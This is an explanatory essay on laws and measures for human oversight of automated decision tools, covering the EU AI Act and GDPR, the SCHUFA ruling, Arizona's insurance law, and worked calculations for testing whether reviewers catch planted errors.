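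None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also softened a separate duty on staff training, so organisations must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

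Older systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private companies have no final deadline. A lender could therefore keep using a 2027 scoring tool for years. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid major updates, even when a tool's training data no longer resemble the cases it scores.

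### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Organisations can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and the person can usually demand that a human reconsider the result. Wilson and colleagues point out that most AI systems probably fall outside this protection because a person takes part in the decision. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by adding an employee who always agrees with the tool.

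The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and banks decided whether to lend. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would be mere preparation, and Article 22 might cover neither company. The court saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented in this way. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

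Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* says the ruling puts duties on the scoring agency as well as the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

A regulator could test whether a bank draws strongly on a score by comparing similar applicants on either side of the bank's cut-off. If the bank refuses 97% of those just below it and 10% of those just above, the score almost entirely determines those decisions, no matter who signs the letter. But the bank could make its staff look independent by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, so changing the tool's answer shows that staff influence decisions, but not that they use judgement.

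The GDPR and the AI Act also call for different roles. Baum and Laux note that many readers take Article 22 of the GDPR to require a person without whom no decision can be made, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct a system that would otherwise keep running. A clerk who must approve every loan may satisfy that reading of Article 22 but lack both the knowledge and the time for the oversight Article 14 requires.

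Article 22 of the GDPR may change. EDRi, a digital-rights campaign group, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states' draft dropped a proposal to weaken it. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

### Insurance, agents and nuclear weapons

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, deals with the kind of decision at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit. Before a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an AI tool. It is easy to show that a doctor signed each denial but much harder to show that the judgement was independent, particularly if the insurer rewards agreement with the tool. The law would probably not have helped the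 nH Predict patients, because federal rules displace most state regulation of private Medicare plans.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies that use AI agents to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also advises them to check regularly whether that approval works. The framework comes closer than the other rules to calling for evidence of results, but it is voluntary.

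The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. These political promises rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they do little about a leader who launches because an AI tool wrongly reports an attack, as some participants did in Tao's experiment. Outside inspectors also cannot check whether governments keep the promises.

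| Rule | What the person must be able to do | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Oversee with competence, training, authority and support | The deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsider an automated decision | The organisation that decides, including some that only supply scores |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each medical denial independently | The insurer and its medical director |
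| Singapore's framework | Approve an agent's important actions | The company, voluntarily |
| Nuclear commitments | Decide whether to use the weapons | Each government, with no outside check |

### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do more harm than having no policy. They assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence mostly does not support. An agency can then use the promise of oversight to justify a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool harms someone, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues).

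Whether a mandate for human review does harm overall depends on how much it encourages adoption. Suppose a tool would wrongly deny benefits to 100 people a year, and mandatory reviewers would catch 20 of those errors. If the agency is going to buy the tool anyway, the mandate spares 20 people a year. But if the mandate raises the chance of adoption from 60% to 90%, the expected number of wrongful denials rises from 60 to 72. When reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the mandate increases wrongful denials if it raises the chance of adoption by more than 25% in relative terms. This calculation leaves out the mistakes staff would make without the tool. Including them would make adoption look better.

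Some evidence suggests that companies respond to such incentives. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues describe the criticism that this exclusion gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones. Green can accept this challenge to his argument, because he wants agencies to produce evidence for the particular form of oversight they propose, and the public to review and approve that evidence before the agency adopts the tool. The screeners' record would support the oversight at their hotline, but not the oversight of a tool elsewhere.

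Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it does not rely on human oversight to excuse a bad tool. Article 14 is partly meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy. That answers Green's argument in principle, but a provider that finds accuracy expensive to prove may still rely on the reviewer instead. A regulator can prevent this only by checking both the tool's accuracy and the human oversight.

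A reviewer can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want a person to hear their side, and may have facts the tool never received. This supports a right of appeal more than routine approval of every case, because a reviewer who approves a list usually sees only what the tool saw.

### What effective oversight needs

Researchers have more recently tried to define "effective" oversight precisely enough to test. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor who accepts this definition can't rely on training certificates alone and has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the overseer, which requires a comparison or a test with known errors.

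An overseer can prevent harm only if the relevant warning signs are available in time and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that works in the circumstances. Because all of these conditions must hold, fixing one may achieve little. For example, if warning signs are available in 90% of dangerous cases, and the overseer notices them in 60% of those, interprets them correctly in 80% of those and can act in 90% of those, the overseer prevents about 39% of the harm. Always being able to act would raise that only to 43%, whereas noticing every available sign would raise it to 65%.

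Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for recording who monitors what and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Filling in the template can expose a gap like this, but it can't show how many bad decisions the overseers would stop.

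They also argue that oversight shouldn't rest on one person watching outputs. Others need to examine patterns across many cases and have the power to retrain or redesign the tool, and compliance staff need to enforce the rules. For example, someone who notices that the tool fails on scans from a particular machine can help every patient scanned on it, while a radiologist who corrects one misread scan helps only that patient.

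People asked to oversee an AI often start by checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrating on borderline grades, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

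That last preference is worrying for rare disasters, because reviewers may be least needed on the easy cases. Looking for known weaknesses is more sensible but won't find unknown ones. The workshops recorded what a small group of people found helpful, so they are better evidence about motivation than about how many errors each approach catches. Motivation still matters, since someone who finds the work pointless is unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

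Regulators have yet to turn such research into a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is hard to set a standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14. A checklist is inexpensive and holds every company to the same criteria, but a company can complete it without improving its oversight. An experiment with real reviewers is more informative, but its result may no longer hold when the model, the staff or the workload changes.

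### Measures to collect, and how people could game them

A regulator or company board could combine the two approaches by requiring a few figures from every important system and running experiments on the systems whose figures look bad.

| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Reviewers approve wrong answers | Plant obvious errors or warn reviewers about the test |
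| Needless-override rate | Reviewers spoil correct answers | Approve everything |
| Cases and minutes per reviewer | Reviewers have no time to check | Leave cases open on the screen, or report only the average |
| Accuracy without the tool | Staff have lost a skill or never learned it | Test the best staff on easy cases |
| Share of cases marked "undecided" | Reviewers hide their doubts | Set a quota, or use the option to pass on unwanted work |
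| Share of decisions that depend on one model | Many organisations can make the same error at once | Count two products built on one model as independent |
| Days between an error and its discovery | Harm continues unnoticed | Search less, so that hard-to-find errors never enter the average |
| A named owner who can stop the system | Nobody has both the duty and the power to act | Name someone junior, or punish whoever stops it |

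The catch rate and the needless-override rate should be considered together, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting every answer, or avoid all needless overrides by approving every answer. With both rates and an estimate of the tool's error rate, a board can use the break-even condition to check whether review is worthwhile.

Workload figures should include the spread of review times as well as the average. An average of two minutes per case could mean two minutes each, or ten seconds for nine cases in ten and more than 18 minutes for the rest. The second pattern may mean that reviewers are good at judging which cases need attention, or that they pass most cases without properly checking them. Planting errors among the ten-second cases would help a board tell which is happening.

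Studies disagree about how much skill people lose, so each organisation should have its staff do some cases without the tool and record their accuracy. It can use the same cases to compare how often people choose "undecided" with and without AI. A sharp fall with AI, like the one in the film experiments, is a reason for concern if accuracy has not improved. The count of "undecided" answers is less useful on its own, because a good tool should resolve some doubts.

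A single company can't measure how widely its competitors depend on the same model, so regulators have to do it. Suppose ten hospitals use tools that each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The expected number of affected hospitals is 0.1 a year whether or not they share a tool. But if they all use the same one, there is a 1% chance that all ten are affected at once, leaving patients no unaffected hospital to go to. With independent tools, that chance is practically zero.

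When a fault goes undiscovered, even a small error rate can harm many people. A tool that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1% wrong harms about 300 people if someone discovers the fault within a month, and about 14,600 if it takes four years, as it did with Robodebt. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would not cover a four-year fault. Governance should measure the delay from when the error occurs. Counting from the day OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, for example, would leave out most of the delay.

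A drill is the best way to check whether a system's named owner can stop it. The board picks a day, asks the owner to stop the system, times how long that takes, and checks whether staff can continue safely without it. The drill also shows whether the owner needs permission from someone who would lose money if the system stopped.

### What 60 planted errors can show

Suppose a bank plants 60 wrong answers among its AI tool's outputs, and its reviewers catch them all. It would be a mistake to conclude that they miss nothing. If their true miss rate is m, the chance that they catch all 60 is

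(1 − m)⁶⁰

If the reviewers' true miss rate were 5%, they would have about a 4.6% chance of missing none of the 60 test cases. A test with no misses therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n tests without a failure, which here is 3/60, or 5%. If the reviewers had missed two of the 60, the limit would have been about 10%.

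The result also applies only to the reviewers as a group. If 20 people split the 60 errors evenly, each saw only three. Someone who catches all three could still miss up to 63% of such errors, so the bank shouldn't use this test to certify individuals.

A larger problem is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch every obvious error but only 30% of subtle ones, and a fifth of the tool's real errors are subtle. If the bank plants only obvious errors, reviewers will catch all of them in the test but miss 14% of the real ones. Planting 6,000 obvious errors instead of 60 would only make the bank more confident in the wrong miss rate.

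The bank can reduce this bias by reusing real errors it discovered late, since someone has already missed those. People who did not build the tool should choose the rest of the planted errors. The bank also has to withdraw each planted error before it affects a customer. If planting errors makes reviewers more alert, the bank has to keep doing it, because the catch rate may fall once reviewers know the test is over.

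### Strengthening review, setting limits, or not deploying

If the measures show that review is weak, an organisation can improve it, give people a different job, or do without the tool. Suppose a hospital group handles 100,000 prescriptions a year, and 100 of them contain a dangerous combination of drugs. Pharmacists working without AI spend three minutes on each prescription and catch 80 of the 100, while an AI tool catches 90.

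Under strengthened review, pharmacists still spend three minutes on every prescription. Suppose they catch half of the dangers the tool missed when they see its answer first. Checking before they see it raises that share to 80%, assuming their mistakes are independent of the tool's.

Alternatively, the group can limit in advance which prescriptions the tool may clear. Pharmacists check every prescription that involves the riskiest drugs, without seeing the tool's answer, and the tool clears the others. Suppose these checks cover 5,000 prescriptions and 60% of the dangers that the tool misses. Pharmacists also audit 2,000 of the other prescriptions at random. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a faulty update made the tool miss 50 of the 100 dangers instead of ten.

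| Policy | Hours of checking a year | Dangers missed | Dangers missed after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Review everything after seeing the tool's answer | 5,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Review everything before seeing the tool's answer | 5,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Set limits and audit | 350 | 5 | 26 |

Checking first is safest in both columns, but saves no labour. Setting limits prevents about as many dangers as reviewing with the tool's answer in view, and takes 7% of the hours. But it depends on knowing in advance where the danger lies. If the riskiest drugs accounted for only 10% of the tool's misses, about nine dangers would get through instead of five. All the figures leave out false alarms, which could cancel some of the benefit if they delay treatment.

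The random audit would do little to detect the fault in this example. After the faulty update, about 20 missed dangers would be spread among 95,000 prescriptions that nobody routinely checks. An audit of 2,000 would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding even one of them in a year. Testing the tool on 60 known dangers after every update would work much better, because the faulty version would miss about 30 of them, compared with six before the update.

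An organisation can also combine these policies. Sharma and Pursiainen leave split-second decisions to software and have people set the limits in crises. For cases in between, they suggest that people supervise routine maintenance of the electricity grid, with the power to interrupt it, and that restoring service after a failure require a person's approval, because a mistake there could cause serious harm. Baum and Laux give a similar example from driving, where nobody can approve an emergency stop in time but someone can decide beforehand how sensitive the brakes should be.

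Setting limits suits decisions that are too fast or too numerous to review, provided that people can describe the dangerous cases and the system can't exceed its limits. It is a poor choice when the limits only repeat the tool developer's assumptions. For example, the owner of a dam model could have required an engineer to examine every dam with an unusual core, but only if someone had thought to ask about cores.

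The case against deploying a tool is strongest when people already do the task reasonably well without it, a mistake is irreversible, and nobody can test the tool on realistic failures. Under Green's proposal, the organisation that wants the tool would have to show that these concerns do not apply. But rejecting a tool can also cause harm. In the prescription example, the group would miss 20 dangers a year without the tool, instead of two with it as a second check. The group could start by having pharmacists check every prescription before the tool does, and let the tool clear some prescriptions alone only after it has passed tests on the dangers that matter most.
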